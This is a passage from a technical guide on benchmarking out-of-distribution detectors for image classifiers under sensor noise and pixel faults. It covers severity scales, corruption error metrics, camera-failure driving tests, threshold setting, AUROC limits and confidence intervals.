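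Pixel-fault tests usually specify a number of bad pixels, which means little without the image size. The table gives the share of pixels affected for several settings. For impulse noise, a pixel is affected if at least one of its three colour values changes.

| Setting | Pixels affected | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Canon T3i after ten years, ISO 400 | 58 of 17.9 million | 0.0003% |
| Phone camera after ten years, ISO 400 | 291 of 19 million | 0.0015% |
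| One bad pixel in a 224×224 image | 1 of 50,176 | 0.002% |
| Lowest rate in the FixPix experiments | – | 0.01% |
| One bad column on the Canon's sensor | 3,456 of 17.9 million | 0.02% |
| Single-pixel faults in MaxiMask's training images | 32–80 of 160,000 | 0.02–0.05% |
| One bad pixel in a 32×32 image | 1 of 1,024 | 0.10% |
| 200 bad pixels in an image of 61,440 pixels | 200 of 61,440 | 0.33% |
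| Five bad pixels in a 32×32 image | 5 of 1,024 | 0.49% |
| Impulse noise, CIFAR-10-C level 1 | about 30 of 1,024 | 3% |
| Impulse noise, ImageNet-C level 1 | about 4,400 of 50,176 | 9% |
| Impulse noise, ImageNet-C level 5 | about 30,700 of 50,176 | 61% |

Five bad pixels in a CIFAR-10 image make the share of defective pixels about 1,500 times what is predicted for the Canon after ten years. About 58,000 of the Canon's sensor pixels would have to fail to damage the same share of its picture after cropping it to a square. Even one bad pixel in a 32×32 image is about 300 times the Canon's predicted share, so an image this small can't represent a realistic rate of isolated faults.

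Impulse noise is even less like real pixel defects. At the mildest ImageNet-C setting, it would affect about 1,500 pixels even if it replaced all three colours of a pixel together.

The share of affected pixels measures how widespread the faults are, but not how strong they are or how much of their effect remains after the image is downsized. A severity scale for pixel faults should therefore state at least the share of affected pixels, the size of the change in each, and the resolution at which the simulation applied it.

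### Why resolution matters

In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations*, an early version of the ImageNet-C paper, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2018) remark that results on corrupted 32×32 images do not predict robustness on larger images. The 2019 paper that replaced it nevertheless came with CIFAR-10-C, a dataset of 32×32 images, which many researchers use because experiments on small images take less compute.

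Compared pixel by pixel, CIFAR-10-C is a milder test than ImageNet-C, because its strongest Gaussian noise (σ = 0.10) falls between levels 1 and 2 of ImageNet-C. But a small image also gives a network fewer pixels over which to average out the noise. A fairer comparison would first shrink the ImageNet-C image from 224 to 32 pixels across, averaging each block of 49 pixels into one. Ignoring clipping, this divides σ by 7 and multiplies the photon scale by 49.

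| Noise | ImageNet-C after shrinking | CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian σ, level 1 | 0.011 | 0.04 |
| Gaussian σ, level 5 | 0.054 | 0.10 |
| Shot c, level 1 | 2,940 | 500 |
| Shot c, level 5 | 147 | 50 |

By this comparison, CIFAR-10-C is the harsher test, and the strongest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C falls between levels 1 and 2 of CIFAR-10-C. Neither comparison suits every network, because networks differ in how they combine neighbouring pixels. A detector's results at one resolution are therefore weak evidence about its results at another, even when the corruption type and severity level have the same names.

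### Testing only at level 5, or leaving it out

The ImageNet-C test set has 75 corrupted copies of each of 50,000 photographs, or 3.75 million images. Using only one severity level cuts this to 750,000, and some researchers choose the highest.

*Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (Nam, Kim and colleagues, 2025) studies confidence estimates for classifiers that keep adapting to new images after deployment. For CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C, it uses only severity level 5. Classifiers can still recognize many of these small images at that level. A ResNet-50 adapted with a method called TENT classified 77% of the CIFAR-10-C images correctly, averaged over 15 corruption types, when each test stream contained a single type.

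Zaigrajew and colleagues made the opposite choice for ImageNet-C, excluding level 5 because the damage often hides the object and makes classification impractical. They judged this from example images and did not report a recognition test with volunteers. The two groups used different image sizes, so their choices about level 5 conflict less than they appear to.

Testing an OOD detector only at level 5 mostly shows whether it detects severe damage. It shows little about how the detector handles mild grain, where the classifier is usually still right and an alarm may do more harm than good. Even level 1 of ImageNet-C is not especially mild. Hendrycks and Dietterich made a companion dataset, ImageNet-P, for weaker damage. Each of its noise sequences is a clean photograph followed by copies with very slight noise, and the score measures how often the classifier's answer on a noisy copy differs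 from its answer on the clean photograph.

According to the dataset page *CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-10-P* (2019), each corruption file starts with 10,000 test images at level 1 and ends with the same images at level 5. A quick trial on the first few thousand images therefore covers only the mildest level. Because all five levels show the same photographs, testing all of them gives less independent evidence than the number of images suggests.

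### How averaging can reverse a ranking

Researchers often report a single average over the levels. The following accuracies are invented.

| Classifier | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Average, 1–5 | Average, 1–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 85% | 75% | 40% | 10% | 60% | 72.5% |
| B | 80% | 74% | 66% | 52% | 38% | 62% | 68% |

Classifier B does better than A on the average of all five levels, but worse if the test leaves out level 5. Dividing by AlexNet's errors would not change either ranking, because within one corruption type it divides both classifiers' totals by the same number.

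An equal average treats every level as equally common. Hendrycks and Dietterich's formal definition of corruption robustness weights corruptions by their approximate real-world frequency, but their benchmark score weights every level equally. If a camera produced level 1 noise in 70% of its pictures, level 2 in 20% and level 3 in 10%, A would be right 87.5% of the time and B 77.4%.

Combining levels can also make a detector look better than it is. Suppose a test has 100 images at level 1, of which the classifier gets 10 wrong, and 100 at level 5, of which it gets 90 wrong. A detector that measures only the amount of noise gives every image at the same level the same score. Within either level, its AUROC for finding the classifier's errors is 0.5, no better than guessing. Over all 200 images, an error scores higher than a correct answer in 8,100 of the 10,000 possible pairs and ties in another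 1,800, so the AUROC rises to 0.90. The detector separates the two levels, but it doesn't separate errors from correct answers within either level. Reporting the AUROC for each level alongside any average would show this.

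## Measuring the classifier under noise and pixel faults

The value of a detector's flags depends on how often the classifier is wrong. Suppose a detector flags 300 of 1,000 noisy images. If the classifier gets 50 wrong, the detector rejects at least 250 correct answers. If the classifier gets 600 wrong, all 300 flags could be useful. Researchers therefore measure the classifier first, at every severity level. Under the error target, they also have to record which images the classifier got wrong.

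### Corruption error

Hendrycks and Dietterich call their AlexNet-based score the corruption error, or CE. Let E(s) be the share of images that a classifier gets wrong at severity level s of one corruption type, and let A(s) be the same share for AlexNet. Then

CE = [E(1) + E(2) + E(3) + E(4) + E(5)] / [A(1) + A(2) + A(3) + A(4) + A(5)]

The average over the 15 corruption types is the mean corruption error. A second measure, relative corruption error, first subtracts each network's error on clean images:

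relative CE = [E(1) + … + E(5) − 5·E(clean)] / [A(1) + … + A(5) − 5·A(clean)]

In the example below, the clean error rates are close to those of ResNet-50 and AlexNet, and the others are invented.

| Network | Clean | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Total, levels 1–5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested classifier | 24% | 48% | 57% | 72% | 88% | 95% | 360 |
| AlexNet | 44% | 74% | 85% | 94% | 98% | 99% | 450 |

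The corruption error is 360/450, or 80%. The relative corruption error is (360 − 120)/(450 − 220) = 240/230, or 104%. The tested classifier makes fewer mistakes than AlexNet at every level, but noise raises its error rate by 48 percentage points on average, compared with 46 for AlexNet.

The relative formula is easy to misread because the paper writes the clean error after the summation sign without brackets. Subtracting it once instead of five times gives 336/406, or 83%, which makes the classifier appear to lose less than AlexNet.

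Relative corruption error also puts accurate classifiers at a disadvantage under heavy noise. AlexNet is wrong on 44% of clean images, so its error can rise by at most 56 points, while the other classifier's can rise by 76. If noise made both wrong on every image, the other classifier's relative corruption error would be 76/56, or 136%, even though it did no worse than AlexNet.

A detector's designer can't learn from either measure how many images the classifier got wrong. Hendrycks and Dietterich accept any baseline in place of AlexNet, even a hypothetical classifier that is always wrong. With that baseline, the corruption error is the average error rate, here 360/500 or 72%. For a detector test, the error rate at each level is even more useful.

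The metric for ImageNet-P is the flip probability, which counts changed answers instead of errors. If the answers on three of a photograph's 30 noisy copies differ from the answer on the clean original, the flip probability is 10%. Calculating it requires no labels, so an operator could do it with pictures from their own camera, but a classifier that gives the same wrong answer every time has a flip probability of 0%, the best possible score.

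### From AlexNet to large pre-trained models

In Hendrycks and Dietterich's 2019 results, resistance to noise improved more slowly than accuracy on clean images. The noise columns give the corruption error in percent.

| Network | Clean error | Mean corruption error | Gaussian | Shot | Impulse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| VGG-11 | 31.0% | 93.5 | 97 | 97 | 100 |
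| VGG-19 | 27.6% | 88.9 | 89 | 91 | 95 |
| VGG-19 with batch normalisation | 25.8% | 81.6 | 82 | 83 | 88 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2% | 84.7 | 87 | 88 | 91 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7 | 80 | 82 | 83 |

ResNet-50 makes 45% fewer errors than AlexNet on clean images but only 17–20% fewer under noise. VGG-11 is much better than AlexNet on clean images but no better under impulse noise. ResNet-18 even makes fewer errors than VGG-19 under all three types of noise, although it makes more on clean images.

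By these figures, noise also reduced ResNet-50's accuracy more than AlexNet's. If AlexNet's average error under shot noise is *a* percent, ResNet-50's is 0.82*a*. Noise therefore adds 0.82*a* − 23.9 points to ResNet-50's error and *a* − 43.5 points to AlexNet's. The first number is larger whenever *a* is below 109, and *a* cannot exceed 100. The same holds for impulse noise, and for Gaussian noise unless AlexNet was wrong on about 98% of the images or more. Across all corruption types, Hendrycks and Dietterich found only negligible changes in relative robustness between AlexNet and ResNet. The newer networks did better mainly because they had a lower error rate on clean images.

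Much larger models resist image changes better. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. They measured how often each model misclassified an altered image after classifying the original correctly, and averaged this rate over six groups of changes. These groups included ImageNet-C, geometric masks, drawings, and random shifts in colour and brightness.

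ResNet-50 lost nearly 50% of its correct answers. The best model, DINOv2-G, lost 10.3%. It has 1.14 billion parameters, about 45 times as many as ResNet-50, and learned from 142 million selected images without using labels. To separate the effect of model size from that of training data, Zimmerli and colleagues fitted this formula:

loss in percent = 137.67 − 0.46 · log₁₀(training images) − 12.53 · log₁₀(parameters)

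Ten times as many parameters reduce the loss by 12.5 percentage points, compared with half a point for ten times as many training images. If model size is left out of the fit, the reduction for ten times as many images rises to 3.2 points. Larger models also tended to have larger training sets (the correlation was 0.59), so it is uncertain how much of the reduction is due to each. The formula predicts a loss of about 20% for DINOv2-G, twice the real figure, so model size and the number of training images leave much unexplained. Zimmerli and colleagues think careful selection of the training images explains part of the difference.

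This is only indirect evidence about noise. If all 15 corruption types in ImageNet-C count equally, the three noise types contribute about a thirtieth of the average over the six groups, so a model could raise this score a lot without improving much on noisy images.

### Why noise disrupts convolutional networks

A convolutional network slides small filters across the image, and many filters in its first layer compare neighbouring pixels to find edges. The simplest such filter subtracts the left pixel from the right one. Its response to a clean edge with a contrast of 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, is 0.1.

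If both pixels have independent noise with standard deviation σ, the noise in the response has standard deviation σ√2. At the mildest Gaussian setting in ImageNet-C, σ = 0.08, this is 0.11, which is already larger than the edge.

Later steps can turn this random variation into a steady false signal. Many networks replace negative responses with zero, so positive and negative noise no longer cancel out. They may then apply max pooling, which keeps only the largest response in each small block. In a block of four independent noisy responses from a plain wall, the largest is about 0.12 on average, so later layers receive a slightly stronger signal from the wall than they did from the clean edge. Batch normalisation can't correct for the extra signal because it rescales responses using averages stored during training on clean images.

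Real filters usually average over more pixels, so this example exaggerates the effect. It still suggests that noise should do the most harm where an image is plain.

Cavey, Dolan and Stock (2020), in *Strategies for Robust Image Classification*, saw such a pattern when they added Gaussian noise to two datasets. Accuracy fell from 97.4% to about 18% on MNIST digits, which have plain black backgrounds, and from 86.9% to about 63% on CIFAR-10 photographs. They attribute the difference to the backgrounds, though they also used a different network for each dataset. They report a noise variance of 0.05, or σ = 0.22, which is more than twice the σ of the strongest Gaussian noise in CIFAR-10-C.

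### Training on noisy images

Adding noise to the training images, called noise augmentation, can recover most of this lost accuracy. Cavey and colleagues tried three methods on CIFAR-10:

- Training only on noisy images raised accuracy under the strongest noise by 21 percentage points, to about 84%.
- Mixing clean and noisy images, with more noisy ones as training went on, brought accuracy at every tested noise level to within one point of the original 86.9%.
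- Starting from the network trained on clean images, replacing its output layer with several new layers and retraining it all on noisy images gave about 85%, on clean images as well.

The second method also worked well on MNIST, where it raised accuracy under the strongest noise by about 75 points.

In each case the network faced the same kind of noise in training and testing. This is why Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the corruptions in their test. They cite Geirhos and colleagues, who found that training on one corruption did not make networks robust to others, and Zheng and colleagues, who found that training on noisy images can cause a network to underfit its training data.

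Zimmerli and colleagues found a similar limit with a different kind of damage. They retrained ResNet-50 with geometric masks laid over half of the training images. The network was then robust to masks of new shapes, but not to masks in new colours. A classifier trained on the independent noise of ImageNet-C may likewise perform poorly on the stripes and coloured blotches of a real camera. Only a test on such noise can show whether it does.

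Noise augmentation also changes which images a detector should treat as normal, because mild grain is in-distribution once the training set contains grainy images. A benchmark report should therefore state the type and strength of noise used to train the classifier.

### Random bad pixels in small images

Cavey and colleagues also altered one to five randomly chosen pixels per image in their two test sets. They set all colour values to 0 for a dead pixel, to 1 for a hot pixel, and to random values for a stuck pixel. They repeated each test 25 times and averaged the results. The table gives approximate results for five altered pixels, where the losses were largest.

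| Simulated fault | MNIST, 97.4% without faults | CIFAR-10, 86.9% without faults |
|---|---|---|
| Dead | Almost no loss | Between stuck and hot |
| Stuck | 30 points lower, about 67% | Smallest loss of the three |
| Hot | 45 points lower, about 52% | 6 points lower, about 81% |

The paper gives these losses in percent, but they are percentage points. For another test, it describes a fall from 86.92% to 31% as a "55% decrease", but the relative decrease is 64%.

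Dead pixels hardly matter on MNIST because most of the image is already black. A hot (white) pixel on that background can look like part of a pen stroke, and max pooling keeps it because it is the largest value in its block. CIFAR-10 photographs contain varied colours and fine detail, so an altered pixel stands out less. The average loss grew roughly in proportion to the number of altered pixels, by about 9 points per hot pixel on MNIST and just over 1 on CIFAR-10.

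Cavey and colleagues conclude that even a single altered pixel significantly reduces accuracy. That describes MNIST fairly but overstates the result for CIFAR-10, where the classifier kept 93% of its original accuracy even with five bad pixels. Five is a far larger share of the image's pixels than ageing damages in a real camera.

Training on simulated faults helped here too, but the choice of fault mattered. Cavey and colleagues tested each retrained network on images with two bad pixels. On CIFAR-10, a network trained with two stuck pixels per image averaged more than 86% accuracy on every fault type. Training with dead pixels lowered accuracy on hot pixels by up to 4 points. Stuck pixels have random colours, including dark and bright ones, which may explain why training on them prepared the network for both extremes.

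A single pixel does far more damage when an attacker chooses it than when it fails at random. Cavey and colleagues describe an attack by Su, Vargas and Sakurai that changes one pixel of a CIFAR-10 image to make a classifier give a chosen wrong answer. The attack tries many positions and colours and uses the classifier's output probabilities to refine the most promising candidates. It searches separately for each image, while a defective sensor has the same bad pixel in every picture. If 1% of the possible positions could change the answer on each image, an attacker who tried them all would always succeed, but a random defect would change it only 1% of the time. The attack therefore shows that a harmful pixel exists, but not how likely a sensor defect is to hit it.

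### Camera failures in driving

Ceccarelli and Secci tested camera failures on images from the road. They chose the failures using failure mode and effects analysis, a method from reliability engineering. For each part of a camera, they listed what could go wrong, why, and how the picture would change. The method normally also ranks failures by risk, but they had no reliable data for such ratings, so their tests can show how much harm a failure does but not how common it is.

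They simulated the failures in 130 configurations, applied them to street images from the KITTI driving dataset, and ran six object detectors on the images to find cars. Object detectors draw boxes around the things they recognise, which is a separate task from OOD detection. Average precision measures how well a detector finds the cars, counting both missed cars and false boxes. In the worst case for dead pixels, with 500 in the image, average precision dropped from 88% to 84%.

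They also tested a self-driving program in CARLA, a driving simulator. The program steered using a single 384×160-pixel camera, and the simulator damaged every frame before the program received it. A run succeeded if the car reached its destination in time without a collision. They tested each simulated camera failure on the same 150 runs, with 50 on straight roads, 50 with one turn and 50 on longer routes. The full experiment had 4,800 runs, and the later version of the paper summarises 2,700 of them.

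Secci published the code and the success rates in *Python Image Failures*. The next table converts those rates into numbers of runs. A failed run ended in a collision or ran out of time.

| Camera condition | Longer routes completed, of 50 | Failed runs, of 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 45 | 5 |
| One dead pixel in a corner | 45 | 6 |
| 50 dead pixels | 40 | 12 |
| 200 dead pixels | 37 | 13 |
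| 1,000 dead pixels | 37 | 14 |
| One vertical dead line | 41 | 10 |
| Three dead lines | 34 | 20 |
| Five dead lines | 26 | 31 |
| Ten dead lines | 35 | 19 |
| Two diagonal lines over the road | 20 | 46 |
| Noise, setting 0.5 | 38 | 13 |
| Noise, setting 1 | 8 | 77 |

The car collided four times with clean images and five times with one dead pixel. For the stronger noise, the paper's collision rates for each type of weather add up to 51 collisions, so the other 26 failed runs ran out of time. In the remaining rows, the number of failed runs is an upper limit on collisions, so the car collided at most 13 times with 200 dead pixels, for example, and at most 10 times with the single line.

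Where a fault lies seems to matter more than how many pixels it covers. Two diagonal lines over the road caused more than twice as many failures as ten straight lines, and increasing the number of scattered pixels from 200 to 1,000 made almost no difference. Each row covers only one arrangement of faults, though, so lines in other positions could give quite different results. The lines' positions may also be why ten lines did less harm than five.

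The smaller differences could be due to chance. In wet, cloudy weather, the car had one collision in 51 runs with 1,000 dead pixels and two with clean images. Ceccarelli and Secci suggest that dead pixels interfere with the program less against a cloudy sky, but a difference of one collision is too small to support this. The program had also been trained on images with random missing pixels and Gaussian noise, so a program without that training might do much worse.

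### What the noise setting in the driving test means

The two noise settings, 0.5 and 1, are standard deviations. Noise this small would be invisible if added directly to pixel values between 0 and 255. Setting 1 was still among the most harmful failures because Secci's code draws a random number z from a normal distribution, converts it to an 8-bit whole number, multiplies the pixel value x by the result, and adds this product to x.

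The conversion drops the digits after the decimal point, so any draw between −1 and 1 becomes 0 and leaves the pixel value unchanged. An 8-bit number can't be negative or exceed 255. On an Intel processor, which Ceccarelli and Secci used, −1 typically becomes 255, and results above 255 start again from 0. If the driving test used this code on 8-bit images, the noise had the following effects.

| Draw z | New value | Share at setting 0.5 | Share at setting 1 |
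|---|---|---|---|
| Between −1 and 1 | x, unchanged | 95.4% | 68.3% |
| From 1 to 2 | 2x, minus 256 if too large | 2.3% | 13.6% |
| From −2 to −1 | 0 | 2.3% | 13.6% |
| Further from zero | Other values | Under 0.01% | 4.6% |

The noise Secci calls speckle behaves more like impulse noise, because it leaves most values unchanged and changes the others drastically. Setting 0.5 changes up to 4.6% of the colour values, which lies between levels 1 and 2 of the impulse noise in ImageNet-C. Setting 1 changes up to 32%, more than the 27% at level 5. Doubling the setting from 0.5 to 1 multiplies the number of changed values by about seven, which is consistent with the increase from 13 failed runs to 77.

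The published script crashes because it loads the image under one name and then refers to it by another. The version used in the driving test must have differed at least in that line, so the shares in the table are a reconstruction. Anyone repeating the test should save a few noisy frames and measure how much their pixel values differ from those of the clean frames.

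## Setting the threshold and computing true-positive rates

An operator must choose a detector's threshold before the camera develops a fault, so usually only clean images are available to set it. Researchers should benchmark under the same restriction, setting the threshold on clean images and then counting how many corrupted images score above it.

### The procedure

1. Divide the photographs into four sets: one to train the classifier and fit the detector, one to tune the detector's settings, one to set the threshold, and one for the test. Keep every version of a photograph in the same set. Anyone who sets the threshold on some of the ImageNet validation photographs, for example, has to leave their ImageNet-C copies out of the test.

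2. Choose a false-alarm rate, such as 5%, before looking at any test results.

3. Score the clean images in the threshold set and sort the scores. With 1,000 images and a rate of 5%, the threshold is the 50th-highest score.

4. Freeze the threshold, along with everything else that affects the score, such as the network's weights and the resizing software.

5. Score the clean test images. The detector should flag about 5% of them.

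6. Score the corrupted test images and report the share flagged for each corruption type at each severity level.

Under the corruption target, the share in step 6 is the true-positive rate. Under the error target, the threshold should be set on clean images that the classifier labels correctly, and only misclassified images count towards the true-positive rate. Under the new-class target, flags on corrupted images of known classes are false alarms, and the true-positive rate has to be measured on images of new classes.

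A detector whose scores are unaffected by a corruption will still flag about 5% of the corrupted images. A true-positive rate of 8% is therefore close to useless, and a rate of 1% means the corruption makes images score as more normal than clean ones.

Activation-range monitors give only a yes-or-no answer, so they may have no setting that produces a false-alarm rate of exactly 5%. Tied scores cause the same problem. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) resolves ties at random in its formal definition, but reporting the detector's actual false-alarm rate is simpler in practice.

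Step 5 can expose mistakes in the setup. Ferreira and colleagues set ODIN's threshold at the lowest confidence it gave any training image, which should make false alarms rare. But in their three new-class tests, ODIN flagged 61%, 99% and 100% of the ordinary images. They attribute this to unreliable confidence values. A mismatch between setup and test could also explain the result, because ODIN's confidences differ very little at a temperature of 1,000. The CIFAR-10 threshold was 0.1007, and the lowest possible confidence with ten classes is 0.1.

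### Why AUROC is not enough

AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds, but a deployed detector uses only one. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, compared ODIN with SNGP, a detector whose output layer approximates a Gaussian process. Both used networks trained on CIFAR-10. The table gives each detector's AUROC and the share of new-class images it missed at a 5% false-alarm rate.

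| New-class images | ODIN | SNGP |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet | 99.1%, missed 4.3% | 97.4%, missed 14.1% |
| LSUN (scenes) | 97.9%, missed 11.4% | 99.1%, missed 5.0% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 89.9%, missed 50.9% | 99.1%, missed 5.0% |

ODIN missed half of the house numbers despite an AUROC of 89.9%. When Humblot-Renaux and colleagues instead set its threshold with the help of CIFAR-100 images, the AUROC was unchanged, but ODIN missed only 17.0% of the house numbers and raised false alarms on 19.6% of the ordinary images.

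They also object to choosing a new threshold for each OOD dataset, since an operator doesn't know which kind of unfamiliar image will come next. *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks* (2018) had earlier pooled several image datasets and used one threshold for all of them. When OOD images are the positives, FPR95 has this weakness because its threshold depends on the OOD scores. When in-distribution images are the positives, 100% minus FPR95 is the true-positive rate for detecting OOD images at a 5% false-alarm rate.

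AUROC can still be a reasonable way to choose between detectors. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for reinforcement learning, injected nine kinds of anomaly, and for eight of them the detector with the best AUROC also had the lowest false-alarm rate at a 95% true-positive rate. On the harder anomalies, however, even the best detector had a high error rate at that threshold.

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues propose the area under the threshold curve (AUTC) as an additional measure. It averages the false-alarm rate and the miss rate over all thresholds from 0 to 1. The AUTC improves as the gap between the scores of familiar and unfamiliar images widens, and a wider gap makes a small error in the threshold less harmful. But rescaling the scores can change the AUTC without changing any decision at the corresponding threshold, so they also recommend reporting error rates at a fixed threshold.

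### Keeping the test corruptions out of tuning

*Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* points out that, in theory, scoring each image by the ratio of its density under the OOD distribution to its density under the in-distribution gives the highest possible true-positive rate at every false-alarm rate. The best score therefore depends on which OOD images the detector will face. Tuning on Gaussian noise can improve detection of Gaussian noise without improving detection of a defective pixel column.

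Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, measured how misleading this can be. Their procedure, OD-test, fits a detector to familiar images, tunes it to separate those images from one outlier dataset, and tests it on a different outlier dataset. It repeats this for every suitable combination of datasets and averages the accuracy, weighting familiar and unfamiliar images equally.

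A plain binary classifier trained to distinguish familiar images from those in one outlier dataset was almost perfect on new images from the same two datasets. Its average accuracy fell to 68% on a third dataset, where guessing would give 50%. In general, accuracy estimates were most inflated for the methods with the most freedom to adapt to the tuning outliers. ODIN did best on larger and more varied images, but its average accuracy on them was below 80%.

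Images of pure noise can be a poor choice for tuning. In *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026) compared them with a method that needs no outside data. The method leaves some classes out of training, treats them as unfamiliar, and repeats this with different classes. VRA, a detector with three adjustable settings that reshapes the network's features, had an AUROC of 72.5% on CIFAR-10 against Tiny ImageNet after tuning on noise, and 88.6% after tuning on left-out classes. The nearest-neighbour detector, which has one setting, scored 91.3% after tuning on noise and 91.4% after tuning on left-out classes.

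Tuning on noise sometimes worked better than tuning on left-out classes. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, VRA detected texture images better after tuning on noise (96.0% against 92.8%). Mondal and colleagues also found that the noise level used for tuning significantly affected the results, although earlier papers had not discussed how to choose it.

For a sensor benchmark, the researcher should hold out whole groups of related corruptions. Gaussian, shot and speckle noise are so similar that tuning on one does much of the tuning for the others. Impulse noise and randomly placed stuck pixels also belong in the same group. The researcher could tune on blur, weather and digital corruptions, test on noise and pixel faults, and then rotate the groups.

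*DCV-ROOD Evaluation Framework* (Urrea-Castaño, Segura-Kunsagi and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar rotation for unfamiliar classes. It splits the familiar images so that every part has the same mix of classes, but keeps each unfamiliar class whole so that none appears in both tuning and testing. The same scheme works with corruption groups in place of unfamiliar classes.

OD-test uses the tuning outliers to choose the threshold together with the other settings. For a camera, it is better to tune only the other settings on the outliers and then set the threshold on clean images, which controls the false-alarm rate.

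### What a false-alarm rate costs

A camera that records 30 frames a second produces 108,000 frames an hour. A detector that checks every frame raises 5,400 false alarms an hour at a false-alarm rate of 5%, and still raises 108 an hour at a rate of 0.1%.

One false alarm an hour would require a rate of about 0.0009%. If a detector flags none of *n* independent clean images, the 95% upper limit on its false-alarm rate is about 3/*n*, so confirming a rate that low would take 324,000 images without a single alarm. Even with no alarms, the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 can only show that the rate is below about 0.03%, or 32 alarms an hour.

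### Requiring several flagged frames

An operator can reduce false alarms by requiring the detector to flag at least *k* of *n* consecutive frames. If the frames were independent and the detector flagged each with probability *p*, the chance of an alarm would be

P(alarm) = Σ C(n, j) · pʲ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from j = k to n

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose *j* frames out of *n*. The next table uses separate blocks of ten frames, which gives 10,800 blocks an hour, and a false-alarm rate of 5% per frame. The last two columns show how often a block from a faulty camera would raise an alarm.

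| Flags required | False alarms per hour | 60% of faulty frames flagged | 30% of faulty frames flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 4,334 | 99.99% | 97% |
| 3 of 10 | 124 | 99% | 62% |
| 5 of 10 | 0.7 | 83% | 15% |

Requiring five flags would solve the problem for a detector that catches 60% of faulty frames if frames were independent, but consecutive frames are not. A patterned wall that causes a false alarm in one frame will probably cause another a thirtieth of a second later. In the extreme case, where the detector flags either all ten frames of a block or none, 5% of blocks raise a false alarm whatever the value of *k*, which gives 540 false alarms an hour instead of 0.7.

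A fixed pixel fault also persists from frame to frame, so a true-positive rate of 60% could mean that the detector flags every frame from 60% of the faulty cameras and no frames from the other 40%. Voting across frames would then never find the missed cameras, however long they ran. Random noise changes with every frame, so voting helps more when the noise determines whether the detector flags a frame, although the scene still changes slowly.

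Measuring the benefit of voting therefore requires real video in its original order. Ferreira and colleagues tested monitors on a randomly ordered stream of images, which works for scoring single images but removes the link between neighbouring frames. A researcher should run the detector on hours of clean video from many places, count the separate alarms per hour, then repeat the test with simulated faults that stay fixed throughout each recording.

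The batch averages that Techapanurak and Okatani use to predict error rates have the same weakness. If all the images in a batch come from one street, their average score may depend more on the street than on the camera.

### Sampling error

If a detector flags 90 of 100 independent images, its true-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 83% to 94%. This 95% confidence interval comes from Wilson's formula:

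[p + z²/(2n) ± z · √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

Here *p* is the observed share, *n* is the number of images and *z* is 1.96. Two detectors that flag 90 and 86 of the images may well be equally good.

Urrea-Castaño and colleagues give a cruder bound, based on Hoeffding's inequality. With probability at least 1 − δ, the measured rate differs from the true rate by at most √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)). For δ = 0.05, this is 13.6 percentage points with n = 100 images and 1.4 with n = 10,000. The resulting interval is wider than Wilson's in this example because the bound has to hold for any true rate.

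The threshold also has sampling error. If 50 of 1,000 clean images score at or above it, the true false-alarm rate is probably between 3.7% and 6.4%. At 30 frames a second, that is about 4,000 to 6,900 false alarms an hour. With 10,000 clean images, the range for the rate narrows to about 4.6% to 5.4%.

These calculations assume independent images. Every picture from a camera has the same defective pixels, so for pixel faults the unit of sampling is the fault pattern, not the picture. Suppose a benchmark applies 20 patterns to 500 photographs each, and the detector flags every picture with 18 of the patterns and no pictures with the other two. The true-positive rate is 90%. Treating the 10,000 pictures as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of 89.4% to 90.6%, but treating the 20 patterns as the sample gives an interval of about 70% to 97%.

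Most cases are less extreme. If each of several patterns has *m* pictures, the effective number of independent pictures is roughly

total pictures / [1 + (m − 1) · ρ]

where ρ is the correlation between the detector's decisions on two pictures with the same pattern. With ρ = 0.1, 10,000 pictures with one pattern contain about as much information about other cameras as ten pictures from ten different cameras. Spreading the same 10,000 pictures over 100 patterns raises the effective number to about 920. A benchmark with only one pattern can't even estimate ρ.

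A bootstrap, which resamples the test data many times, can account for both patterns and photographs. It is easiest if every pattern appears on every photograph:

1. Make a table of the detector's decisions, with one row for each fault pattern and one column for each photograph.
2. Draw as many rows as the table has, at random and with replacement, so that some patterns appear several times and others not at all.
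3. Draw the columns in the same way.
4. Calculate the share of flagged pictures in the new table.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a few thousand times. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results give an approximate 95% interval.

Including the uncertainty in the threshold requires resampling the clean threshold images too and recalculating the threshold in each draw. A comparison of two detectors should use the same draws for both and calculate the interval for the difference between their rates. Different severity levels of the same photograph should stay together in each draw. With only a handful of patterns, the interval will usually be too narrow, and more resampling can't correct for having too few cameras.

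### When the detector responds to something else

Clean and corrupted images often differ in more than the corruption. JPEG compression is the best-documented example. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) tested a classifier trained with Gaussian noise on the strongest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C. The classifier labeled 57% of the images correctly when the researchers added the noise in memory, but only 10% of the released JPEG files, although people can hardly see the difference. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) therefore counts the in-memory and JPEG versions of a corruption as separate types.

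These results concern classifiers, but a detector can be just as sensitive to compression. If its true-positive rate is already high at level 1 and hardly rises at higher levels, it may be responding to compression. The control is to run clean images through the whole corruption program at zero strength and save them in the same format as the corrupted ones. If the detector flags much more than 5% of these copies, it is responding to the file processing.

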